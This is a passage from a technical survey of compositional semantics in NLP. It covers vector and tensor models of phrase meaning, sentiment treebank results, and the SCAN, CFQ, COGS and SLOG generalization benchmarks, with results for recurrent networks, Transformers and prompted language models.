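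The median rank was 170 for the matrices, 257 for addition, 448 for the noun's own vector and worse than 1,000 for multiplication. One possible reason for multiplication's poor result is that it worked better on the uncompressed vectors of 10,000 numbers, so it did not benefit from the compression to 300 numbers that the other methods used. The matrices also failed badly on 27 percent of the phrases, though some of these failures may be due to flaws in the counted vectors used as targets. The counted vector for "historical thing" was closest to "different today", whereas the predicted one was closest to "historical reality". Baroni and Zamparelli suggested that for rare phrases the prediction may be better than the count, but they had only a few examples to support this.

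The method is productive by design. Once "red" has a matrix, it applies to any noun with a vector, and the output can go into the next matrix, as in "sad little red hat". However, the method is not fully systematic, because it learns "green" in "green chair" separately from "green" in "the chair is green", and knowledge of one does not carry over to the other.

A matrix followed by a simple nonlinear step can do more. Liang and Potts illustrate this with "unpredictable", which is praise for a rollercoaster or a movie and criticism of an airplane or a website. They describe each noun by two features, concrete and interactive:

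| Noun | Concrete | Interactive | "Unpredictable" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| rollercoaster | 1 | 1 | good |
| movie | 0 | 0 | good |
| airplane | 1 | 0 | bad |
| website | 0 | 1 | bad |

No weighted sum of the two features separates the good cases from the bad, for the same reason that no sum of word weights could handle "not bad" and "not good" in Minsky and Papert's objection. The small network multiplies the noun's vector by a matrix, squashes each result into the range from 0 to 1, and then takes a weighted sum. With the weights chosen, "unpredictable rollercoaster" scores about 0.96 and "unpredictable airplane" about 0.03.

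### Grammar as the recipe

Coecke and colleagues extended the idea from adjectives to whole sentences. Their grammar, like Zettlemoyer and Collins's, gives each word a type that lists what it needs. A noun has type n. A transitive verb has type nʳ s nˡ, a sentence (s) that lacks a noun on each side. In "John likes Mary" the types are

n (nʳ s nˡ) n → s

where each noun cancels against the matching slot of the verb. Every cancellation in the grammar corresponds to an operation on vectors, so the grammatical analysis of a sentence is also the recipe for computing its meaning. Nouns remain vectors, and a transitive verb becomes a three-dimensional block of numbers, or tensor. Its entry c(i, j, k) says how strongly feature i of the subject and feature k of the object contribute to feature j of the sentence:

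sentence(j) = sum over i and k of subject(i) · c(i, j, k) · object(k)

If the sentence has only one feature, its truth, the block flattens into a table. Let the two noun features be "dog-like" and "man-like", with dog = (1, 0) and man = (0, 1), and let "bites" be

| | bitten is dog-like | bitten is man-like |
|---|---|---|
| biter is dog-like | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| biter is man-like | 0.1 | 0.2 |

"Dog bites man" then has the value 0.9 and "man bites dog" 0.1. If "puppy" is (0.8, 0.2), "puppy bites man" has the value 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, although the table has no entry for puppies. If the table and the vectors contain only ones and zeros, the calculation reduces to Montague's, in which a sentence is either true or false.

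Some researchers had earlier proposed using Smolensky's tensor products to bind word vectors to grammatical roles. In that scheme, sentences with different structures have vectors with different numbers of dimensions, which makes them impossible to compare. In Coecke and colleagues' model, all sentence vectors have the same number of dimensions.

The 2010 paper contained no experiment. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh (2011), in *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, tested its model on simple sentences with a subject, verb and object, and Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, describe the model's match with human judgments as good. The main obstacle to going further was how many numbers each verb needs. If nouns and sentences have 300 numbers each, every transitive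 verb needs 300 × 300 × 300, or 27 million, and a verb like "give", which takes one more noun, needs 8.1 billion. No text contains enough examples of each verb to estimate them.

### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Socher and colleagues replaced separate functions for separate words with one trained function that combines any two phrases. They also narrowed the target from meaning to how positive or negative a phrase is. Earlier datasets had labels only for whole sentences or documents. Socher and colleagues took 11,855 sentences from movie reviews, used a parser to divide each into nested phrases, and paid people online to rate all 215,154 phrases. Three people rated each phrase by moving a slider, without seeing the sentence it came from. The researchers then grouped the ratings into five classes, from very negative to very positive.

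Their network follows the parse tree from the bottom up. For "not very good" it first combines "very" and "good" into a vector p₁ and then combines "not" with p₁. Both steps use the same formula, in which [b; c] is the vector of the left part followed by the vector of the right part:

p = tanh( W[b; c] + [b; c]ᵀ V [b; c] )

The term with W is a weighted sum, as in the additive methods. The term with V multiplies pairs of numbers from the two vectors and adds the products using learned weights, and tanh maps the total to between −1 and 1. The products let the contribution of "not" depend on the phrase it negates, which a weighted sum alone cannot do. At every node of the tree a classifier predicts the rating from p, and training adjusts W, V and the word vectors together to reduce the errors at all nodes.

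| Percent correct | All phrases, five classes | Sentences, five classes | Sentences, positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (naive Bayes) | 67.2 | 41.0 | 81.8 |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 71.0 | 41.9 | 83.1 |
| Average of word vectors | 73.3 | 32.7 | 80.1 |
| Tree network without V | 79.0 | 43.2 | 82.4 |
| Tree network with a matrix per word | 78.7 | 44.4 | 82.9 |
| Tree network with V | 80.7 | 45.7 | 85.4 |

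The tree networks were clearly better on phrases, especially short ones, where one wrong combination decides the rating. On whole sentences the gap was small. In the positive-or-negative test, they beat a model based on counts of words and word pairs by 2.3 points, or about 42 of 1,821 sentences. Before the treebank, the best systems scored below 80 percent on this kind of task. The count-based model reached 83.1 percent when trained on the new labels, so the labels account for more than half of the progress.

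The methods differed much more on negation. Socher and colleagues took 21 positive sentences and their negations, and checked whether each method changed its prediction from positive to negative. The network with V did so for 15 of the 21 pairs, the network with a matrix per word for 11, the network without V for 7, and the word-pair method for 4. A program that marked every sentence containing "not" as negative would also do well on this test, so they tested negated negative sentences too. "The movie was not terrible" is less negative than "The movie was terrible", but it does not mean that the movie was good. The network with V made its prediction less negative in 81.8 percent of these cases, and the next best method did so in 54.6 percent.

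They also tested the methods on 131 sentences of the form "X but Y" in which the two halves have different ratings. Readers usually give more weight to the second half. A method succeeded only if it correctly rated both halves and the phrase that joins them. The network with V was the best method available, but it succeeded in only 41 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for word pairs.

Unlike later networks, Socher and colleagues' network is compositional by construction, since the vector of each phrase depends only on the vectors of its two parts. A parser supplied the structure, so the network did not have to learn it. The phrase vector does not keep its parts intact. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2020), in *Symbolic, Distributed, and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, recall Tim van Gelder's 1990 distinction between concatenative composition, which keeps the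 symbols intact inside the whole, as writing does, and functional composition, which requires only a reliable function from parts to whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded the concatenative kind. Smolensky's vectors at least allow exact recovery of the parts, but Socher and colleagues' network compresses two vectors into one of the same length, and nothing guarantees that the words can be recovered.

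### Networks without trees

Researchers kept using the treebank as a test after newer models outperformed the network. In 2014 Yoon Kim reached 88.1 percent on the positive-or-negative test with a network that uses no parse trees and slides small filters over three to five words at a time. An improved tree network nearly matched it a year later, with 88.0 percent. In 2018 Google's BERT, a language model trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia before any training on movie reviews, reached 94.9 percent, also without parse trees.

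These scores mix the effect of the tree with the effect of the data, so they do not show that structure is useless. Kim started from word vectors trained on 100 billion words of news, while Socher and colleagues' network started from random vectors and learned everything from the reviews. But access to more data was also a practical argument against trees, since a network that reads plain text can train on any text. Such a network also does not inherit a parser's mistakes, and it uses the same weights for every construction. Abzianidze and colleagues add that the Transformer, the design behind BERT and today's language models, consists largely of weighted sums and matrix multiplications, so it can imitate most of the earlier composition methods where they help.

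### "Every", "some" and "not"

Sentiment is an easy test because it depends mostly on words like "dull" and "wonderful". But much of a sentence's meaning depends on words that have little content of their own. Liang and Potts note that "every", "no", "not" and "might" often have the most dramatic effects, and that these effects vary with the word's place in the sentence. Counting contexts hardly helps with these words, since they occur next to almost everything.

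Similarity also cannot represent logical entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A dog barked" entails "An animal barked", but not the other way around, whereas the cosine of two vectors is the same in both directions.

The direction of entailment also depends on the determiner. "Some dog barked" entails "some animal barked", but "no" reverses the direction, so "no animal barked" entails "no dog barked". "Every" behaves like "no" in this respect. Abzianidze and colleagues point out that vector addition cannot represent this reversal. Subtracting the vector of "some animal" from that of "some dog" cancels "some" and leaves dog − animal. Subtracting "no animal" from "no dog" leaves the same difference, so any rule that determines entailment from it must give "some" and "no" the same answer.

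In the small world of Rex, Fido and the cat Tom again, a word's vector can have one position for each individual. "Dog" is then (1, 1, 0), and if both dogs bark, so is "barks". Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 2, the number of barking dogs. "Some dog barks" is true if this number is above zero, "no dog barks" if it is zero, and "every dog barks" if it equals the number of dogs. If Fido is silent, the number is 1, so "some" is true and "every" is false. A count vector like (6, 5, 7) doesn't allow this calculation, because it records how often people write about dogs running, not which dogs run.

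The word "every" does not fit the tensor model directly. In the version with only ones and zeros, adding an individual to the noun can make a false sentence true but never a true one false, whereas adding a silent dog can make "Every dog barks" false. In 2019 Jules Hedges and Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh solved this by using one dimension for each set of individuals, and proved that the ones-and-zeros version agrees with the standard logical account of quantifiers. However, the number of dimensions doubles with each added individual, so three individuals need 8 and twenty need more than a million. The logic also comes from the sets, so word counts from text contribute nothing to it.

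Mike Lewis and Mark Steedman took a different approach in 2013, combining logic with word statistics. Their program turned sentences into logical forms, with hand-specified logic for words like "every" and "not". It used counts from a large body of text only to decide which content words express the same relation. The program could draw some inferences with quantifiers that required combining several sentences. This seems the most convincing answer of the period, though it again required a parser and a formal language.

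In the same year, Samuel Bowman asked whether a network could learn the logical words from examples. He trained a tree network of the kind Socher and colleagues had used on short artificial sentence pairs, such as "some dog walks" and "some animal walks", labeled with the logical relation between them, then tested it on patterns of reasoning he had withheld. The network handled all but a few of them. The vocabulary was tiny and the network was still given its trees, so the result left open how a network would do if it had to find the structure itself.

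## SCAN: testing whether a network can use a new verb

Bowman's network received a tree for every sentence. By 2018 the leading translation systems were networks that received only a sequence of words and had to learn any structure from examples. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) tested such networks for an everyday human ability. Someone who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Their dataset, SCAN, pairs simple English commands with the actions that carry them out.

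### Commands and actions

The commands use 13 words, and the answers use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). Every word has a fixed effect. In the rules below, u is the action of a verb, and x and y are the action sequences of whole phrases.

- "jump": JUMP, and likewise for "walk", "run" and "look"
- "turn left": LTURN
- "u left": LTURN u
- "u opposite left": LTURN LTURN u
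- "u around left": LTURN u LTURN u LTURN u LTURN u
- "x twice": x x
- "x thrice": x x x
- "x and y": x y
- "x after y": y x

The rules for "right" are the same with RTURN. ("Turn" can also precede "opposite" and "around", and then adds no action besides the turning.) The command "walk twice after jump around right" works out as follows:

- "walk twice": WALK WALK
- "jump around right": RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP
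- the whole command: RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP WALK WALK

The grammar has no recursion, so it generates a finite number of commands. Four verbs can stand alone. Those four and "turn" can each take either direction in three ways (plain, "opposite" and "around"), which makes 4 + 5 × 2 × 3 = 34 phrases. Each phrase can occur once, "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. Any two of these can combine with "and" or "after", which adds 102 × 102 × 2 = 20,808 commands, for a total of 20,910.

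The rules thus settle in advance what each command means, as any test of compositionality must.

### Four ways to divide the data

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. An encoder updates a vector after reading each word of the command. A decoder starts from the final vector and produces one action at a time, and each action becomes part of the input to the next step. Some versions added attention, which gives the decoder access to the encoder's vectors for all the words. Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants, normally five times each, on four splits.

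| Split | Test commands | Best variant for the split | Best variant overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "Jump" | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The random split was easy even with little training data. Training on 4 percent of the commands gave about 93 percent correct, though training on 1 percent gave only about 5 percent. But the parts of a test command had usually occurred in training. For example, the test set contained the new command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", and the training set contained each half of it 83 times in other combinations. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this split tests only what Hadley called weak systematicity.

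In the length split, the training commands needed at most 22 actions. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" needs 16 + 9 = 25, so it belongs to the test set, although all its words appear in training. The variant that did best across all the experiments succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words. The longest action sequences in training had always come from commands of that length, so the network succeeded only where the test resembled its training. Part of the problem was that the networks stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the decoder to produce the right number of actions, the accuracy of the best variant on this split rose from 20.8 to 60.2 percent.

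### Why "turn left" worked and "jump" did not

In the last two splits, the network trained on one command in isolation and on every command that did not contain it. Lake and Baroni repeated the isolated command until it made up about a tenth of the training examples. The two commands seem equally easy to a reader, yet the network reached 90 percent accuracy with one and about 1 percent with the other.

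The difference is that training included the action LTURN in thousands of longer sequences, even though it never included "turn left" in a longer command. "Left" produces LTURN after any verb, so "walk left and jump left" gives LTURN WALK LTURN JUMP. The action JUMP occurred only as the complete output for "jump", so training never rewarded combining it with another action. "Turn left" is therefore a much weaker test of whether the network can use a new expression.

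The encoder's vectors also show that the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs. The command most similar to "run" was "look", with a cosine of 0.73, while the command most similar to "jump" was "run", with a cosine of only 0.15. The network therefore did not apply to "jump" what it had learned about the other verbs.

Even the network's success with "turn left" was odd. In a typical run it made 45 errors, all on commands that join plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. It got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. A person who understood the longer command would surely understand the shorter one.

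### Adding examples, and the word "daxy"

Lake and Baroni conceded that a learner who sees "jump" only by itself may lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They suspected that people would manage anyway, but did not test people in this paper. They gave the network some of that evidence by adding a few longer commands with "jump" to the training set. With 8 of these commands, the network got 38.3 percent of the remaining commands right. With 16 it got 77.8 percent, and with 32 it got 88.4 percent.

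They took this gradual recovery as a sign that the network had not learned rules. A learner with the rule that "x twice" means x x needs only the meaning of "jump" to understand "jump twice". The scores show that the network generalizes well from several examples of a word in use, but not from one definition.

A small translation experiment gave a similar result. Lake and Baroni trained a network on 10,000 short English and French sentence pairs, plus a thousand copies of "I am daxy" and its translation, "je suis daxiste". They then tested eight sentences, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". The network translated only "he is daxy" correctly. It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

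### What SCAN measures

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, repeated the experiments with a better training procedure, setting aside a tenth of the training examples to decide when to stop training. Their best network reached 12.5 percent on "jump", 58.2 percent with one added example and 99.6 percent with 32. In the "daxy" test, it translated 70.8 percent of the sentences correctly from English to French and 54.2 percent from French to English. Some of the original failure was thus due to training, but the "jump" score remained low without added examples.

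Their main objection was that a network can succeed on SCAN without keeping track of what it has already produced. The actions for each phrase form one unbroken block, so the network can move a pointer along the command and translate it piece by piece. To test this, they removed the connections that feed the previous action back into the decoder. They also reversed the task to make a second dataset, NACS, in which the network must find a command for a sequence of actions. Four left turns, for example, can be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", so the network has to remember whether it wrote "around" or "opposite" to know if "twice" should follow.

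| Recurrent network with attention | SCAN, random | NACS, random | SCAN, "turn left" | NACS, "turn left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal decoder | 100.0% | 99.8% | 81.1% | 44.1% |
| Decoder without its previous output | 100.0% | 61.1% | 92.0% | 18.6% |

The damaged network did as well as the normal one on SCAN, or better, but much worse on NACS. Even if translating piece by piece is what a compositional system does, a network that can do only this would be of little use for ordinary translation, where the choice of a word often depends on the words before it. A high score on SCAN is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to compose, but Bastings and colleagues' objection does little to explain away the low scores on "jump".

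Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, tested a convolutional network, which processes several neighboring words at once. It scored 69.2 percent on "jump" and 56.7 percent on a later split that withholds every combination of "around" and "right", where a recurrent network had scored 2.5 percent. It got almost nothing right on the length split, because it had learned no vectors for positions beyond those in training.

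Dessì and Baroni found that the network's errors were spread evenly, whereas they should have clustered around particular words, such as "thrice", if it had learned some of the rules and missed others. For example, it executed "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". The network generalized to more than two thirds of the new commands without anything resembling a set of rules, which makes a sharp distinction between rules and mere association look less useful.

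### Five tests instead of one

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, argued that the debate had stalled partly because researchers meant different things by a compositional network. They separated five properties. Two are familiar: systematicity, which they test with known parts that never occurred together in training, and productivity, which they test with sequences longer than those in training. The other three are:

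- Substitutivity: the network's answer stays the same when a synonym replaces a word.
- Localism: it gives a phrase the same meaning inside a larger expression as it does on its own.
- Overgeneralization: it applies a rule even to exceptions at first, as children do when they say "goed".

Their test language consists of instructions for editing strings of letters. "Append swap F G H , repeat I J" means to exchange the first and last letters of F G H, write I J twice, and join the results, which gives H G F I J I J. To test localism, they make a network process the two smaller instructions separately, feed it the results, and compare its answer with the one it gives for the whole instruction. A network that works from the smallest parts outward should give the same answer both times.

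SCAN tests only systematicity, with the "jump" split, and productivity, with the length split. Testing each ability separately is useful because success on one is weak evidence of success on the others, as the convolutional network's results showed. Hupkes and colleagues also point out that any network that answers new test questions must be recombining something, so asking which parts and rules it uses is more informative than asking whether it is systematic.

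### Specialized networks and more verbs

Lake and Baroni had suggested two general remedies: building more structure into networks, and training them on many small tasks with shared rules. They warned against special devices that would solve SCAN and little else. In 2023 they tried the second remedy themselves.

Several specialized networks soon did well on "jump". *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes one that uses word order only to decide which word to attend to next, and translates that word without regard to its neighbors. Learning that "jump" means JUMP is therefore enough to translate it in new commands. The design relies on words keeping the same meaning in every context, which is true of SCAN but often false of English.

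Other researchers changed the training data with a method called GECA, which creates additional examples by exchanging fragments that occur in similar surroundings. According to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), it reached 82 percent on the "jump" and "around right" splits but less than 52 percent on harder SCAN splits, which make the word combinations in the test set as different as possible from those in training.

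Adding verbs was more revealing. SCAN has only three verbs that behave like "jump", so a network can easily learn each one separately. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) added nonsense verbs such as "qwert" to the training commands, keeping the amount of training data about the same. Their small Transformers, with about a million weights, failed almost completely on "jump" with no added verbs, scored about 3 percent with 10, and reached as much as 93 percent with 90. Adding new sentence structures helped in the same way when the researchers withheld a structure instead of a verb.

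This result suggests that the original failure may have been due largely to the training data, although Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks rather than Transformers. A Transformer can learn to treat a new word as a verb if its training data includes enough different verbs to favor learning the general pattern. By contrast, a program with explicit rules like LUNAR's would need only a new dictionary entry.

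### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues at Google solved SCAN without training a network on it, in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They used in-context learning, which means that a language model can often do a new task from a few examples in its input. They gave the model code-davinci-002 eight examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones and fourteen of how to translate commands into actions.

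For "look around right thrice and walk", the model first lists the smaller problems: "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". It then translates them in that order. Each answer becomes part of the input for the next problem, so each step is small.

On the length split, this method got 99.7 percent of the commands right. Chain-of-thought prompting, which used the same fourteen worked translations but did not break down the command, got 16.2 percent, and examples without explanations got 16.7 percent. Older models also improved but scored lower. Code-davinci-001, for instance, went from 0.4 percent with unexplained examples to 60.7 percent with this method.

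In six of the 13 errors, the model misread "twice" or "thrice" after "around". In one of these, it worked out that "run around right" repeats a turn and a run four times, but then wrote nine repetitions for "thrice" instead of twelve. In the other seven errors, it treated "after" as "and".

However, people supplied much of the structure. Zhou and colleagues chose the fourteen examples to cover the meaning of every construction in SCAN, and the other eight showed the model how to break commands into parts. The model also wrote repetitions in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a separate script expanded, so it did not have to write out the long sequences that the recurrent networks had failed to produce. In a separate test, the model expanded the shorthand itself with 99.7 percent accuracy. The experiment shows that a language model can apply a compositional procedure very reliably when someone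 lays it out, but it gives less evidence that the model would find the procedure by itself.

Later work supports the idea that the procedure around a model matters. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model on short tasks unrelated to SCAN. The model generalized better to tasks 2 to 64 times as long when it could write programs that split up the input and pass the pieces to separate language model calls. It learned for itself how to divide the work, though the surrounding software made this possible.

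### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave 16 language models five to eight SCAN examples and asked them to answer 1,000 commands. They also tested the models on MiniSCAN, a similar task with nonsense words. For instance, "synieusk" translates as "flauw" and "synieusk glaently" as "flauw flauw flauw", so "glaently" works like "thrice". The table gives the scores for direct answers.

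| Model | SCAN | MiniSCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.1% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 1.1% |
| Average of 16 models | 62.8% | 20.9% |

Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the averages slightly, to 60.0 and 17.2 percent. As in 2022, reasoning step by step did not help when nobody showed the model how to break the problem down.

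Further training on SCAN does not reliably solve the benchmark either. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on SCAN's own training sets. On the length split, the models scored 11.9 and 18.4 percent, rising to at best 23.4 and 22.7 percent after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network scored 20.8 percent in 2018. The Llama and Qwen models date from 2024 and are small by 2026 standards, but they are thousands of times larger than the 2018 networks. Models trained on short sequences apparently still struggle to produce longer ones.

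### Whether a high score answers the original claim

A public benchmark becomes less informative with age. Anyone can download all the SCAN commands with their answers, and language models learn from text collected on the web, so a model may have been trained on the test items, a problem called contamination. Zheng and colleagues note that contamination may affect SCAN to some extent. The lower scores on MiniSCAN are consistent with this but do not prove it, because a language model in effect already knows what "twice" and "left" mean, whereas in MiniSCAN it has to infer the meaning of every word from 14 examples.

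Memorization is unlikely to explain the 2022 result. If code-davinci-002 had memorized the answers, it should also have done well when prompted with plain examples, but it scored only 16.7 percent.

Even without contamination, SCAN does not test whether a language model can use a new verb. "Jump" was new to Lake and Baroni's networks, which had no earlier training on English, but a language model has been trained on many sentences containing "jump" before it is tested on SCAN. A fair repetition would need a word that the model has never seen, used in ways it has not been shown.

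Lake and Baroni's narrower claim, that standard recurrent networks did not extract systematic rules from SCAN's training data, has held up fairly well, though better training raised some scores. Moisio and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that neural networks can extract such rules given more varied data, which Lake and Baroni's results never ruled out. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) adds that a training method that does not itself generalize compositionally can still produce a model that does when it learns from examples in its input.

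Lake and Baroni also had a practical reason to care about rules. They suspected that networks need so much training data partly because a network cannot learn "daxy" from one example and then use it in any sentence, as a person can. Language models have since become far better at using new words, but they train on vastly more text than any person will ever read.

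## CFQ, COGS and SLOG: from sentences to logical forms

SCAN's answers are lists of actions, so it cannot test whether a network works out who did what to whom. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers returned to the task of LUNAR and GeoQuery, turning English sentences into database queries or logical forms, and published three larger datasets for it. Programs generated the sentences from grammars, so the researchers knew exactly which combinations the training sets contained.

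### CFQ: familiar atoms in unfamiliar compounds

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) introduced Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a dataset of 239,357 questions, many of them about films and the people who make them. Each question is paired with a query for the public database Freebase. "Who directed Elysium?" is paired with a query for every x such that x is a person and x directed the film with Elysium's code. A harder example is "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?"

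Keysers and colleagues call the rules that generate the questions "atoms" and combinations of these rules "compounds". Suppose the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Both sets have the same verbs and the same two question patterns, but no combination of verb and pattern occurs in both.

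To measure how much two sets differ, they use

divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. For atoms, α is 0.5. Each verb in the example makes up half of the verbs in both sets, so the sum is √(0.5 · 0.5) + √(0.5 · 0.5) = 1 and the divergence is 0. For compounds, α is 0.1. Every pairing of verb and pattern has a share of zero in one of the two sets, so the sum is 0 and the divergence is 1.

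The low α for compounds gives more weight to whether a compound occurs in training than to how often it occurs. A compound that makes up half of both sets adds 0.5 to the sum. If it makes up half of the test set but only 1 percent of the training set, it adds 0.34, whereas with α at 0.5 it would add 0.07. Compound divergence is therefore high only when most test compounds are almost absent from training.

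Keysers and colleagues built three hard splits with a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of 0.02. A random split has a compound divergence of zero, and splits by question or query length reach only 0.06 and 0.18. A recurrent network and two kinds of Transformer each got more than 95 percent of the queries right on the random split, but their average accuracy on the hard splits was below 20 percent. Accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, and *-CFQ* (2020) notes that this is also true of networks designed for compositional generalization.

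Prompting closed most of this gap. In 2022 Andrew Drozdov and colleagues adapted least-to-most prompting, the method that had solved SCAN's length split, to CFQ. The language model first broke each question into its grammatical parts, and the method then selected matching worked examples from a pool of about 1 percent of the training data. It averaged 95 percent accuracy on the hard splits. As with SCAN, people had designed the procedure for dividing the problem.

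Training a model on CFQ without such guidance works less well. Fu and Liu used the same Llama and Qwen models as in their SCAN experiment. After training on CFQ's hard splits, the models scored 81.1 and 78.7 percent on average. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct elements and correct structure raised these scores to 83.9 and 80.8 percent, mainly by moving correct answers to the top of the model's list. On one hard split, Llama produced a correct query within ten attempts for about 83 percent of the questions, with or without reinforcement learning.

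### COGS: 18 lexical gaps and three structural ones

A split with high compound divergence may not correspond to any distinction that linguists recognize. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, therefore chose the gaps between training and test sentences by hand, and made sure that the tested combinations never occurred in training. The answers are logical forms. For "A hedgehog ate the cake" the network must produce

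\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

Each x stands for a thing or an event, and its number is the position of the corresponding word, counting from zero. x₂ is an eating event, x₁ is its agent (the one who eats) and x₄ is its theme (the thing eaten). The asterisk marks a noun with "the".

COGS has 24,155 training examples and 21 types of generalization, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Eighteen types are lexical:

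- Nine put a word in a new grammatical role. "Hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog."
- Six put a verb in a new construction. Training includes "The crocodile blessed William", and the test includes "A muffin was blessed."
- Three depend on the kind of verb. In "The cobra helped a dog" the cobra is the agent, but in "The cobra froze" it is the theme, because freezing happens to it.

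The other three types are structural. In one, phrases like "on the table" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two test nesting depth. Training sentences contain up to two levels of nested clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") or prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table"), and test sentences contain three to twelve.

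Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer and two recurrent networks from scratch. All three got 96 to 99 percent right on new sentences of familiar kinds. On the generalization set, the Transformer got 35 percent right and the recurrent networks got 32 and 16 percent. Nearly all their correct answers there were on lexical cases. In about 90 percent of the errors on nested structures, the network ended the logical form too early. The networks failed even on three to five levels of nesting, which people can understand.

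More examples helped only with the lexical types. When the training set had a hundred examples of each new word instead of one, the Transformer's overall score rose from 35 to 63 percent. A Transformer five times as large did no better than the original.

Part of the failure came from how Kim and Linzen trained the networks. They stopped training once the error on familiar kinds of sentences stopped falling, but a network's ability to generalize may keep improving after that point. In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained a Transformer for longer, among other changes, and reached 81 percent. It still got none of the structural types right.

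Overall scores on COGS are therefore misleading. Since 18 of the 21 types are lexical, a network can score 86 percent without interpreting any new structures. Fu and Liu's Llama model scored 81.1 percent on COGS and 83.9 percent after reinforcement learning, but they do not report scores for each type, so it is unclear how well the model handles new structures.

### SLOG: 17 kinds of new structure

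Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023), in *SLOG*, extended the three structural types to 17, again with 1,000 test sentences each. They fall into four groups:

- Six test nesting depth. Training includes up to two levels and also four, and the test includes three levels and five to twelve. The new kind of nesting is center embedding, in which each clause interrupts another, as in "the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased".
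- Four put a modifier in a new position. Prepositional phrases and relative clauses modify only direct objects in training, but subjects ("The cat that froze smiled") or indirect objects in the test.
- Two concern indirect objects that have moved from their usual place, as in "the cat that Emma gave a cake to" and "Who did Noah give the cake to?"
- Five are new kinds of question. They ask about the subject of an active verb ("Who froze?"), the subject of a passive verb, or the direct object of a verb like "give", or they contain a modified noun, or they reach into another clause, as in "What did Emma say that the cat found?"

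Li and colleagues built SLOG's training set by combining COGS's training data with thousands of new sentences, for a total of 32,755 examples. The additions include relative clauses on direct objects, simple questions such as "What did Emma see?", and standalone phrases such as "the cat that Liam fed". Two 2026 papers by Zichao Wei wrongly state that SLOG has the same training set as COGS and that this set contains no relative clauses or questions.

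A Transformer trained from scratch got 27.1 percent of the test sentences right. Two Transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, T5 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, got 40.6 and 40.1 percent. The AM parser, which combines meanings using built-in algebraic rules, got 70.8 percent.

### How the AM parser combines meanings

The AM parser uses neural networks to choose a small piece of meaning for each word and to decide which words belong together. Two fixed operations then assemble the pieces. *Apply* fills an empty slot in one piece with another, and *Modify* attaches a modifier to a piece. For "The cake on the table burned" the steps are:

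1. "Burned" supplies an event with an empty slot for its theme, and "on" supplies a relation with an empty slot for a location.
2. *Apply* puts "table" in the slot of "on".
3. *Modify* attaches "on the table" to "cake", which remains the main element.
4. *Apply* puts the main element, "cake", in the theme slot of "burned".

The same operations build "Noah ate the cake on the plate", so moving a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject needs no new rule. But the networks have to choose the right pieces and links, and they did so in only 57.6 percent of the SLOG sentences with prepositional phrases on subjects.

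Transformers often connected a verb with the nearest noun. Given "A cat on the mat froze", they tended to produce a logical form in which the mat froze. T5 got 97.5 percent of sentences like "A fish was given to a cat on the mat" right, but only 9.7 percent of sentences like "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish", where "the mat" comes between the verb and the fish.

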